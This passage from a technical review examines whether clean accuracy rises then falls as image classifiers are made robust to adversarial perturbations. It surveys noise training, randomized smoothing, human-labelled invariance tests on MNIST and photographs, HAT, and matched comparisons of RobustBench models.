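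Their clearest rise in accuracy is on artificial data, made up of 4,674 points in a plane, divided into two classes. They used a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and repeated the experiment 1,200 times. Clean accuracy rose from 99.53% without noise to 99.78% at a noise level of 0.007, then fell to 97.35% at 0.03. The error rate more than halved at the peak, and the gain was far outside the margin of error.

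Training noise helped the forest but not a nearest-neighbour classifier, which supports the idea that noise helps by removing jaggedness. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each point the label of the closest training point, which already keeps its boundary well away from the training data. Its accuracy was higher than the forest's and did not change as training noise increased to 0.007.

The experiment doesn't link that gain to slope. A random forest's output changes in jumps, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite no matter how much noise is in the training data. Slope would be meaningful for the CIFAR-10 network, but Siedel and colleagues did not measure it.

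Class separation didn't predict where accuracy would peak, either. For the points in the plane, half the separation was 0.004, and the best noise level was nearly twice that. For CIFAR-10, half the separation was 0.106, and the best noise level was about a tenth of that.

#### Why random noise is a weaker test than an attack

Fawzi and colleagues showed that, with nearly flat boundaries, a classifier can withstand random noise and still fail against a much smaller, well-aimed change. Random changes to different pixels mostly cancel out, while an attacker can choose changes that all move the score in the same direction. If a score gives all $d$ pixel values the same weight, an attacker who can move each value by ε shifts the score $\sqrt{3d}$ times as far as uniform noise of the same size typically does, or 96 times as far for a CIFAR-10 image. Siedel and colleagues note that training for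 one kind of robustness brings only limited improvement in the other. Their peak concerns resistance to noise, so a network trained at a noise level of 0.01 can't be assumed to be any harder to attack than an ordinary one.

### Majority votes over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns resistance to random noise into a guarantee against attacks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier, show it many copies of an image with different random noise added, and predict the label it gives most often. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. If the most common label gets a share $p_A$ of the votes and the next most common gets $p_B$, the prediction can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

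$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With two classes, σ = 0.5 and 90% of the votes for "cat", the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so in practice the guarantee rests on a large random sample and holds with high probability.

The guarantee holds because moving the image slightly barely changes the distribution of noisy copies around it, so the vote can't change abruptly. The function $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $p$ is one class's share of the vote, has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$. Doubling the noise halves this limit. Randomized smoothing therefore also imposes a known slope limit, but on the vote instead of on the network.

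Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a linear two-class classifier with noise leaves its decisions unchanged. More noise makes the vote change more gradually, but the majority switches at the same place, so the gentler slope does not by itself lower this classifier's accuracy.

Smoothing changes labels where a boundary bends or a region is small. In one dimension, a region narrower than about 1.35σ loses its label even at its centre, because more than half of the noisy copies land outside it. Losing such regions would raise accuracy if their labels were wrong and lower it if they were right.

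The published results show only a loss of accuracy. The table gives clean accuracies from Cohen and colleagues and from *CEAR* (2026), which applies smoothing to groups of networks. The columns use different datasets and methods, so only the trend within each is meaningful.

| Noise σ | Slope limit on the transformed vote | ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues | CIFAR-10, *CEAR* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 67% | – |
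| 0.5 | 2 | 57% | 70% |
| 1.0 | 1 | 44% | 47% |

Stronger noise makes up for this loss only at large attack budgets. In the *CEAR* results, the system with σ = 0.5 has higher certified accuracy than the one with σ = 1.0 up to a radius of 1.25. The two are equal at 1.5, and at 2.0 the system with σ = 1.0 has 5% certified accuracy and the other has 0%.

These figures can't rule out a rise at much lower noise. A standard ResNet-50 labels about 76% of ImageNet correctly, and accuracy has already fallen well below that at σ = 0.25. That noise is about 43 times stronger than the noise that gave Siedel and colleagues their small gain on CIFAR-10. In a 224 × 224-pixel photograph, its ℓ2 length is typically 97, while the method certifies against changes of length 3 or less. Researchers also usually train the underlying network on noisy images, so the drop in accuracy combines the effects of that training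 and the vote.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, found that the certified radius of individual images peaked at intermediate noise. Such a peak can occur because more noise increases the factor σ in the formula for $R$ but makes the vote less decisive. For CIFAR-10, the noise level that gave the largest radius varied widely from image to image.

They therefore built a system in which one smoothed network sets the noise level for each image and a second one classifies it. The guarantee still holds if that level stays the same throughout the certified neighbourhood. At radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, certified accuracy was 16 to 20% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods that adapt the noise to the image. If the best amount of smoothing differs this much between images, a single threshold for a whole dataset is only an average, and some images will be over-smoothed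 well before smoothing reaches it.

### Adding constant pixels

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, started by raising accuracy and then examined what happened to robustness. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images by inserting rows and columns of pixels that always have the same value. A ResNet-18 trained on the enlarged images had a clean accuracy of 95.63%, compared with 90.47% on the originals. Accuracy under a PGD attack at ℓ∞ 8/255 fell from 0.07% to zero.

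They attribute both changes to steep boundaries along the new dimensions. The inserted pixels never vary in training, so training does nothing to keep the network's output from changing sharply when an attacker alters them. As a test, they attacked the enlarged images and then reset the inserted pixels to their original value. Accuracy on the attacked images returned to 88.11%, so most of the accuracy lost to the attack was due to changes in the inserted pixels.

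That result is convincing within its scope, but it provides little evidence about a trade-off, because the ordinary network had almost no robustness to lose (0.07%, or 7 images in 10,000). Enlarging the images also gave the attacker far more pixels to change. In the main experiment, each image became 25 times larger, and the attacker could change every inserted pixel by the full 8/255.

The reset also doesn't show that the network is stable when only the original pixels change. Bai and colleagues used attacks that ignored the reset, and they say they don't offer it as a defence. A simpler 10-step attack left only 60.02% accuracy after the same reset, so the recovery depends on how much a given attack alters the original pixels. A fair test would confine the attacker to those pixels from the start.

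They inferred the steepness from where the attacks went and from a plot of the loss along an attack path. They didn't compare the average slopes in the old and new directions with each other or with the slope of the ordinary network.

Their own variations also weaken the claim that steep new dimensions produce the gain in accuracy. When the spacing of the original pixels was a multiple of the step with which the network's first layer scans the image, resetting helped much less. With a spacing and step of 2, accuracy after the reset was 0.01%, so the attack no longer depended on the inserted pixels. Yet clean accuracy was still 95.13%, nearly as large a gain as when the attack did depend on them.

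The cause may instead be the first layer, which moves across the image two pixels at a time. This discards a lot of detail from a photograph only 32 pixels wide and much less from an enlarged one. Hou and Liu's ordinary ResNet-18 reached 95.09% on CIFAR-10 with no inserted pixels, so the control that scored 90.47% may have been a poor choice.

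## Tests for classifiers that ignore meaningful changes

Under the rise-then-fall hypothesis, accuracy falls because the classifier has stopped responding to its input. Clean accuracy can't confirm this, because a network can misclassify unaltered images for many reasons. Some researchers have therefore tested for excessive insensitivity directly, by altering an image until people give it a different label and then checking whether the network's prediction also changes. On handwritten digits, robust networks fail this test more often than ordinary ones, even though their clean accuracy is only slightly lower.

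### How the test works

An ordinary attack looks for a small change that switches the network's label, and assumes that the correct label stays the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turn this around. Let $f(x)$ be the network's label for an image it classifies correctly, and $O(x)$ the label that people give. An altered image $x^*$ exposes excessive insensitivity if

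$$f(x^*)=f(x),\qquad O(x^*)\neq O(x),\qquad \|x^*-x\|\le\varepsilon .$$

People must also still recognise $x^*$ as a member of some class. Without the budget ε the test would be trivial, since any truck that the network classifies as a cat would count as an altered version of every cat it classifies correctly. The most informative budget is the one the network was built to withstand, because a failure there means that the network's output stays the same even for changes within that budget that should change the label.

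Pixel distance is a poor guide to whether two images show the same thing. Tramèr and colleagues turn a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, while shifting a digit sideways by one pixel can change more pixels without changing which digit it is. A network that keeps its label under any 20-pixel change will therefore still call the new 5 a 3, and it may also mislabel the shifted digit. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that avoids these errors is as hard as building a perfect classifier, so a single limit on the size of changes is unlikely to suit every image.

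A classifier that ignores meaningful changes can still be very accurate. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same five researchers, gives an example. Points lie on two spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere a point is on. A classifier that ignores ten of the coordinates gets almost every test point right, because the other 490 typically hold 98% of a point's squared length. But changing only the ten ignored coordinates, typically by a total distance of about 0.7, can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. Randomly drawn test points almost never resemble these altered points, so the test set doesn't reveal the fault.

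### Experiments on handwritten digits

Both papers use MNIST, the only image dataset on which networks of the time could withstand large changes. For each test digit, the researchers rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training digits of other classes to find the closest match. They then used one of two methods to make the test digit look more like that match. The first kept the number of changed pixels (the ℓ0 norm) small, and its successful alterations changed 26 of the 784 pixels on average. The second moved every pixel towards the match by up to 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers chose the alterations without using any network, so every network was tested on the same images.

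Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The table shows how many altered digits people gave a new label, and how often each network gave the same new label. Binary-ABS is a robust classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, and the "sparse" network is designed to withstand changes to a few pixels. Brackets mark alterations outside the type or size of change that a network was designed to withstand.

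| Alteration | Digits that people relabelled | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Binary-ABS | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 100 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels | 55 of 100 | 80% | (56%) | 47% | 38% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 21 of 100 | 33% | 0% | 0% | (19%) |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 37 of 100 | 51% | (16%) | 8% | (27%) |

The first row gives agreement on unaltered digits. Agreement is higher at 0.4 than at 0.3 because a larger change is easier for a network to detect. The number of relabelled digits depends on how many people must agree on the new label. When at least 70% had to agree, Jacobsen and colleagues counted 48 changes for the ℓ0 alterations and 14 for ℓ∞ 0.3.

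These samples are small. At ℓ∞ 0.3, the ordinary network's 33% is 7 of 21 images, and the adversarially trained network got all 7 wrong. If each network were equally likely to be correct on an image where they differ, the chance of the same network being correct on all seven would be 1 in 64.

The choice of ordinary network matters more. The 2019 paper's ordinary network agreed with people on 54% of the relabelled ℓ0 digits and none of the ℓ∞ ones, no better than several robust networks. The 2020 paper used a ResNet-18, which agreed with people clearly more often than the robust networks did. The robust networks came from other teams, so they differed from the ResNet-18 in design as well as in training.

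Tramèr and colleagues avoided this problem by training one architecture at a range of ℓ∞ budgets, from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger budgets withstood ordinary attacks better but agreed less often with people on the relabelled digits. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse on these digits than an ordinary network. The insensitivity also extended beyond the training budget. A network trained at 0.2 kept only 6% accuracy under ordinary attacks of 0.3, yet it responded less than an ordinary network to meaningful changes of that size.

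The researchers also tested a network with a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% accuracy on the test digits under any change up to 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by that much, it gave the original label 96 times and agreed with people 63 times. One of the researchers then altered 50 digits by hand. People relabelled 88% of these, and the network agreed with people on 12%. In both tests, a classifier that always gave the original label would have agreed with people just as often. The guarantee is valid, but its accuracy is measured against the original labels, even for altered digits that people now label differently.

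*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that the automated method often mislabels the images it makes, so the paper uses labels from people instead. It also finds that a network trained on ordinary attacks and label-changing alterations at the same time can withstand both fairly well. Robustness therefore doesn't have to make a network this insensitive to meaningful changes, at least when people supply the labels.

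### Why clean accuracy can stay high

Every network in the table labels unaltered digits almost perfectly. Tramèr and colleagues found this puzzling because a network that gives one answer across a region containing both 3s and 5s should make mistakes.

These mistakes can go undetected partly because the dataset has no images where they would occur. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* found that the closest differently labelled training digits in MNIST are 0.737 apart. A network can therefore keep the same answer within 0.3 of each training digit without having to give any image two labels. Yet people relabelled 21 of 100 digits after changes of only 0.3. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so even unlimited digits prepared the same way might never include the altered ones. The separation measured in a dataset can therefore overstate how robust a classifier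 should be.

The network must also do well on new test digits, so it needs features that predict the label and survive large changes. Tramèr and colleagues call these overly robust features. One example is the number of bright pixels. It probably doesn't help much to identify an 8 in handwriting generally, but it is fairly predictive in MNIST, and changes of 0.4 don't destroy the pattern.

Their mathematical version has a true class $z$, equal to +1 or −1, and two features that matter here:

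$$x_1=\frac z2,\qquad\quad x_2=\begin{cases}+z&\text{with probability }\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac1{1+\alpha}\right)\\ -z&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first feature defines the class, and the second is merely correlated with it in a tidied dataset. When α is small, the two nearly always match. With α = 0.02, they match 99% of the time. In the untidied world the dataset is meant to represent, they might match only 50.5% of the time.

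The figures here leave out the small rate of labelling errors that Tramèr and colleagues include for technical reasons. When the ℓ∞ budget is below 0.5, a classifier can use the first feature and be right every time. Above 0.5, an attacker can reverse that feature, so the best robust classifier uses the second one, which withstands any change up to 0.99. Its clean accuracy and its robust accuracy by the dataset's labels are both 99%. But changing the first feature by just over 0.5 alters the true class without altering the prediction, so an attacker can make the classifier wrong about every input. Clean accuracy has dropped by only one percentage point, and a smaller α would shrink the drop.

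Clean accuracy may therefore peak at a different budget from the one where insensitivity becomes harmful. On MNIST, the harm seems to start at a smaller budget. In Tsipras and colleagues' sweep, clean accuracy had not dropped at a budget of 0.1, while Tramèr and colleagues saw insensitivity growing at smaller budgets. The two teams trained different networks, but choosing a budget by clean accuracy alone could easily have produced a network that was already too insensitive.

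If the problem is hidden because the data varies too little, more varied data should expose it. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits that an adversary had slightly rotated and shifted before adding the usual attack. This made it harder to train networks to resist attacks with large budgets, and the networks agreed with people more often on the relabelled digits. Networks trained with large budgets still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

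### Excessive margins

Insensitivity lowers clean accuracy when real test images lie in the region where the answer should have changed. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, argue that adversarial training causes this. An image's margin in some direction is how far it can move that way before the predicted label changes. They found that adversarial training increases the margin more than necessary along certain directions of attack. If the boundary moves too far from the cat images, for example, the classifier will label some dogs as cats.

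Their remedy, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), gives the network a reason to stop the boundary sooner. For each training image $x$, it works as follows:

1. Find the usual adversarial change $\delta$.
2. Make a helper image, $x+2\delta$, by doubling that change.
3. Give the helper the label that an ordinary network assigns to $x+\delta$, which is usually wrong.
4. Train on the helper along with the usual images.

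The network should then keep the correct label up to $\delta$ and switch by $2\delta$, which keeps the boundary between the two. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes HAT as TRADES with this one extra term. According to *HALO* (2025), HAT has a better trade-off than TRADES at similar robust accuracy.

*Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) reports that a ResNet-18 trained with HAT on CIFAR-10 has 84.90% clean accuracy and 49.08% accuracy under AutoAttack. Both figures are about two points higher than Wang and colleagues obtained with standard adversarial training in *Robust Alignment*. A WideResNet trained with HAT has 86.12% clean accuracy and 51.75% under AutoAttack, 1.4 points lower and 0.8 points higher, respectively, than their WideResNet with standard adversarial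 training. These comparisons are rough because the training recipes differ.

Even with HAT, the ResNet-18 is about ten points less accurate than Hou and Liu's ordinary ResNet-18. Either excessive margins cause only a small part of this loss, or HAT corrects only a small part of the excess. At the usual budget, a helper image differs from the original by at most 16/255, and people would normally still give it the original label. So although HAT's gains suggest that a closer boundary helps on new images, they don't show that the network had been missing changes that people would notice.

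Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, make a related argument from a different measurement. They altered CIFAR-10 images and measured how much a ResNet-18's class scores moved. In an ordinary network, random changes moved the scores of misclassified images more than those of correctly classified ones, but in an adversarially trained network under attack, the scores of misclassified images moved less. They conclude that the robust network learned to treat the changes to these images as noise, when it should have used them to position its decision boundary. Their method trains the network's output to change in proportion to changes in the image, and they report gains in both clean and robust accuracy.

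A simpler explanation is that difficult images with low, closely spaced scores could produce the same measurement without any excess of consistency. If an image's top two scores are nearly equal, a small change in the scores is enough to switch the label. The misclassified group also includes images that the network got wrong before any attack. Wang and Liu also agree with *Robust Alignment* that the boundary ends up too complicated, but disagree with it about whether the network has learned the hard images too little or too well.

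### Tests on photographs

Changing what a photograph shows usually takes a larger alteration than robust networks can withstand. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph, and the result was an ℓ2 distance of 19 from the original. Cohen and colleagues' certificates for ImageNet cover distances of 3 at most. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that CIFAR-10 networks trained to withstand changes of 32/255 were already too insensitive, because other researchers had used changes of that size to blend one class into another.

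More recent evidence shows that people sometimes see a different object even at the standard budget of 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. They judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label. For about 280 of these (39%), the network and most of the people chose the same new label.

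In those 280 cases the network responded to a meaningful change just as people did, and the benchmark counted it as an error. The experiment can't count cases where the network missed a meaningful change, because people saw only images on which the network's answer was wrong by the original label. But it suggests how such misses could arise. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks during training also produce images that no longer fit their labels. If so, adversarial training would train the network to label an image "horse" when people see something else.

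Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, compared ordinary ImageNet networks with robust ones trained at 4/255. For example, they changed a photograph of a goose step by step towards a photograph of a dog, choosing directions that left the network's confidence in "goose" almost unchanged. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the final image typically differed from the target photograph by no more than 0.05 in any pixel value, and the network still gave it the original label with high confidence. With the robust version, the largest difference was typically about 0.75.

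By that measure the ordinary network looks far more insensitive, but the result also reflects its familiar oversensitivity, because an image almost identical to a dog photograph that gets the label "goose" is a standard adversarial example. A second measure gives a different ranking. Balasubramanian and colleagues mixed each starting photograph with two of the end results and averaged the network's confidence in the original class over all the mixtures. For ResNet-50, average confidence was 0.56 with ordinary training and 0.83 with robust training. For DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, it was 0.68 with ordinary training and 0.59 with robust training. Nobody asked people to label the mixtures, and most of these changes far exceed 4/255.

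*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used human judges, and its results favour robust networks. The experiment heavily altered photographs from 12 ImageNet categories while keeping the response of one ResNet-50 output unit steady. People recognised the altered photographs more often when the network was robust. Robust networks therefore seem to ignore changes more like those people ignore, though the match was far from complete. This doesn't contradict the MNIST results, which concern the predicted label under changes of limited size.

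The largest recent study with human judges is Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, for example one answering "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four networks agreed with individual people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed around it. Individual people agreed with the majority of the other participants at least 85% of the time.

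The average had to be about 50%, because exactly one of the two networks agrees with any given choice. Individual networks could have scored higher, but none of the four did much better than its rivals. Seventeen other robust networks, which had no role in making the pictures, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Within this group, a network's robustness did not reliably predict how closely it matched people.

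Reznik and colleagues did not include ordinary networks, so their results can't show that robustness caused the mismatch. They cite an earlier experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people tended to agree with robust networks rather than ordinary ones. The pictures also weren't small alterations of photographs, and the training budget doesn't constrain a network's answers to them. None of these experiments on photographs combines the three things that made the digit test informative: new labels from people, changes within the training budget, and an ordinary network for comparison.

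### Whether insensitivity explains the fall

Clean accuracy on photographs starts to fall at budgets too small to change what anyone sees. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Hou and Liu's networks had already lost accuracy at a budget of 1/255. Ignoring changes within that budget can't be the cause, because none of them changes the correct label. Ignoring larger changes might contribute, since the MNIST networks stopped responding to changes larger than those they had trained on, but nobody has measured this at 1/255.

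Other explanations for the loss of accuracy don't require alterations that change the label. One is that robust training discards useful features that are too faint to survive an attack, and another is that attacked images have different statistics from the clean test images. *TART* (2024) proposes a third, that adversarial training smooths so heavily that even very large networks run short of capacity. Xie and Yuille's results with deeper ImageNet networks support this, but the near-perfect fit to CIFAR-10 training images in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* counts against it.

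Excessive insensitivity is a more plausible cause of lower clean accuracy at perturbation sizes of 8/255 and above, where some attacks change what people see. To show that it is a cause, researchers would need to find that the test images a standard network gets right and a robust network gets wrong lie within another class's overextended margin. HAT's two-point gain is indirect evidence that some of them do.

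## Comparisons of published models

Researchers have released hundreds of trained classifiers, and testing them takes much less computation than training a new series of networks. But these models differ in architecture, training data, year and training method, so a pattern across them can't be attributed to robustness alone. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public leaderboard and collection of robust classifiers, lists a robust Swin-L, a large transformer, with 78.92% clean accuracy on ImageNet and an ordinary ResNet-50 with 76.52%. Swin-L is probably more accurate because it is a newer and much larger design, not because it is robust.

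Comparing each robust model with an ordinary one of the same architecture controls for architecture but may leave other differences. A matched pair can show a gain in accuracy, as AdvProp's did, but it gives only two points on a curve, and identifying a peak requires at least three.

### Eighteen ordinary networks

The best-known early comparison is *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, from 2018. It covers 18 ImageNet networks released between 2012 and 2017, none of them trained for robustness. The researchers attacked each network on images it classified correctly, searching for the smallest change that would produce a randomly chosen wrong label. More accurate networks tended to be easier to fool. With $a$ for clean accuracy, the fitted relation for the ℓ∞ norm is

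$$\text{distance}\approx 0.062+0.029\,\ln(1-a).$$

The formula gives a distance of 0.038 for AlexNet, which has 56.9% accuracy, and 0.011 for NASNet, which has 82.7%. The distance shrinks by 0.02 each time the error rate halves.

The fit uses only six of the 18 networks, those on the accuracy–robustness frontier. A network is on the frontier if no other network in the set is both more accurate and harder to fool. Robustness must fall as accuracy rises along the frontier, because otherwise one network on it would beat another on both measures. The downward slope therefore comes from how the researchers chose the six. Even if accuracy and robustness were unrelated, 18 networks would have a frontier of three or four members on average.

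The other networks fit the trend less well. A small MobileNet with 59.1% accuracy was among the easiest to fool, while AlexNet, with nearly the same accuracy, was the hardest. In the ResNet and Inception families, deeper networks were more accurate and also slightly harder to fool under the ℓ∞ norm, contrary to the overall trend. The researchers concluded that architecture matters more than size.

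The formula also can't describe current networks. It gives a distance of zero at 88.2% accuracy, and the best ordinary model in Bunzel's benchmark is 91.0% accurate.

All 18 networks compared in 2018 were fragile, since the strongest attacks succeeded almost every time. The rise-then-fall hypothesis predicts that accuracy increases with robustness among fragile classifiers. The more robust of these networks tended to be less accurate, but this doesn't refute the hypothesis because the networks had many different architectures.

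### Larger collections

Architecture alone can change robustness greatly. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, tested 6,466 small networks that differed in design but were all trained in the same ordinary way. Among networks with the same number of weights, average accuracy under attack ranged from 20% to 41%. These figures are high for networks trained this way because some attacks were as weak as 0.1/255.

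Jung and colleagues also measured how steeply each network's scores change around an image. Flatter networks tended to be more robust to small attacks, but this measure predicted robustness to larger attacks poorly.

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared 326 public ImageNet models in *Beyond Accuracy*. They measured a model's robustness as the share of its clean accuracy that it keeps under two standard attacks. Across the whole collection, more accurate models tended to be more robust. The researchers present this as evidence against the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proposed.

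Their matched comparisons lead to a different answer. In each row of the table, the models before and after the change have the same or nearly the same architecture.

| Change in training | Models compared | Clean accuracy | Share kept under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial instead of ordinary | 11 | 82% to 74% | 0.12 to 0.52 |
| Pretraining on images without labels, then ordinary training | 25 | 81% to 84% | 0.16 to 0.24 |
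| Larger training set (transformers) | 16 | 81% to 84% | 0.21 to 0.17 |
| Updated ordinary recipe, 600 passes | 19 | 79% to 80% | 0.12 to 0.47 |

Adversarial training made models more robust and less accurate. The positive correlation across all 326 models must therefore come from other differences between them, such as better pretraining, which raises both robustness and accuracy. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The correlation isn't evidence against the claim by Tsipras and colleagues, which is about what happens when a classifier has to be robust.

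The updated recipe is the most interesting case for the hypothesis, because robustness nearly quadrupled while accuracy rose by one point, a gain that was not statistically significant. The same models also became far worse at handling blur, noise and similar corruptions, keeping only 6% of their clean accuracy instead of 50%. That would be an odd effect of a smoother decision surface. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the recipe moves the decision boundary away from the images but causes the models to overfit to the kind of photograph in the training set.

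A second possibility is that the attacks were too weak. Both follow the slope of the loss, and the loss can be almost flat around an image even when the decision boundary is close. However, the researchers report very similar conclusions overall with the stronger AutoAttack.

### Robust models and their ordinary counterparts

Bunzel made the most systematic matched comparison in July 2026, using 186 models from RobustBench in four test settings. The accuracy gap is the robust model's clean accuracy minus that of an ordinary model, in percentage points.

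| Test setting | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean gap, all matches | Mean gap, exact matches | Highest single gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 models) | −0.11 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −3.50 | −4.04 (9 models) | +0.40 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −17.47 | −13.96 (10 models) | −6.90 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −8.52 | −8.52 (30 models) | +0.39 |

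Ninety models have an exact match, meaning that someone has published an ordinary accuracy for the same architecture. For another 94, Bunzel used a related architecture. For example, WideResNet-70-16, which has 70 layers and 16 times the basic width, is matched with WideResNet-40-8, which has 40 layers and 8 times the basic width. The remaining two models have no match.

The approximate matches cause a serious error on CIFAR-100. The most robust model, a version of WideResNet-70-16, has 75.13% clean accuracy and a listed gap of −20.21. That implies the matching ordinary model has 95.34% accuracy, but this is the benchmark's figure for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The average gap of −17.47 therefore overstates the loss of accuracy, and the average for exact matches, −13.96, is a better guide.

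#### The two positive gaps

Neither positive gap is good evidence that robustness raises accuracy. The gap of +0.40 points is between a robust WideResNet-70-16, which was trained on additional images and has 95.74% clean accuracy, and its stand-in, again the smaller WideResNet-40-8, at 95.34%. Bunzel reports 96.0% for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, which is also a smaller network. Compared with that figure, the gain would be a loss of 0.26 points. Bunzel counts only two positive gaps in the whole benchmark, but the model ranked first in this setting is also 0.17 points above the same stand-in.

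The gap of +0.39 on ImageNet appears to come from comparing an ordinary network with itself. Bunzel's averages for the 30 ImageNet models, 73.12% clean and 46.69% robust accuracy, can be reproduced only if the 30 include the ordinary ResNet-50 that RobustBench lists for reference, with 0% robust accuracy. RobustBench lists its clean accuracy as 76.52%, exactly 0.39 points above Bunzel's reference figure of 76.13% for an ordinary ResNet-50. RobustBench tests ImageNet models on 5,000 of the 50,000 validation photographs, which is enough to explain a difference of that size.

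Without this entry, the average gap on ImageNet is about −8.8, and no exactly matched robust model in any of the four settings is more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

#### How much depends on the ordinary model

Among exact matches on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the smallest gap in clean accuracy is 2.18 points, for a ResNet-18 that is hardly robust, with a robust accuracy of 1.35%. The next smallest is 2.3 points, for a WideResNet-28-10 with 93.69% clean and 63.89% robust accuracy, compared with Bunzel's reference of 96.0%. The choice of reference matters most when the gap is small. Using RobustBench's own ordinary WideResNet-28-10, which has 94.78% clean accuracy, would cut this gap to 1.1 points.

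The difference in training data could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. The robust WideResNet-28-10 was trained on 10 million artificial images from an image generator, and the reference network was not. If those images would also improve ordinary training, robustness lowers accuracy by more than the gap between the matched networks.

### Why the most robust models are more accurate than other robust models

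The pattern reverses among robust models, where the most robust have above-average clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ten most robust models average 93.65%, compared with 87.49% for all 98. The top ten also exceed their group's average in the other three settings, by 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 norm, 8 on CIFAR-100 and 5 on ImageNet.

The next table sorts the 98 CIFAR-10 models by the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has produced, using the RobustBench leaderboard as of April 2026. Additional images include artificial ones and those used in pretraining.

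| Robust accuracy | Models | Median clean accuracy | Models trained with additional images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, 0% | 1 | 94.8% | 0 |
| Below 40% | 12 | 90.1% | 0 |
| 40% to 50% | 12 | 86.2% | 0 |
| 50% to 60% | 41 | 86.1% | 15 |
| 60% to 65% | 19 | 88.5% | 19 |
| Above 65% | 14 | 93.2% | 14 |

Clean accuracy falls and then rises as robust accuracy increases, the opposite of the pattern the hypothesis predicts. The rise occurs in the groups where every model was trained with additional images. Among models with 50% to 60% robust accuracy, those trained with additional images also average higher clean accuracy (88.2%) than the rest (85.7%).

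#### Better data, larger networks and combined classifiers

Some entries come close to a controlled comparison because one team trained the same architecture with and without additional images. For a WideResNet-70-16 from 2020, the additional images raised clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. The improved network's clean accuracy is still about four to five points below that of an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, which is smaller. The gains from additional images fit Prach and Lampert's finding that robust classifiers lack sufficient training data.

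Larger networks also tend to be more accurate. Of three networks from 2021 trained on the same 100 million artificial images, the smallest, an 18-layer ResNet, had 87.35% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy, and the largest, a WideResNet-70-16, had 88.74% and 66.10%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) likewise links recent robustness results to extra images on CIFAR-10 and larger networks on ImageNet.

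Better training methods can produce the same pattern within one architecture. RobustBench lists three robust ResNet-50s for ImageNet, with robust accuracies of 26.2%, 29.2% and 35.0%. Their clean accuracies rise in the same order, from 55.6% to 62.6% and 64.0%, while the ordinary ResNet-50 has 76.5%. A plot of these four networks would also show a valley. The three robust networks come from different teams and training recipes, so the rising part of the plot reflects improvements in training and is not evidence of how more robustness affects accuracy.

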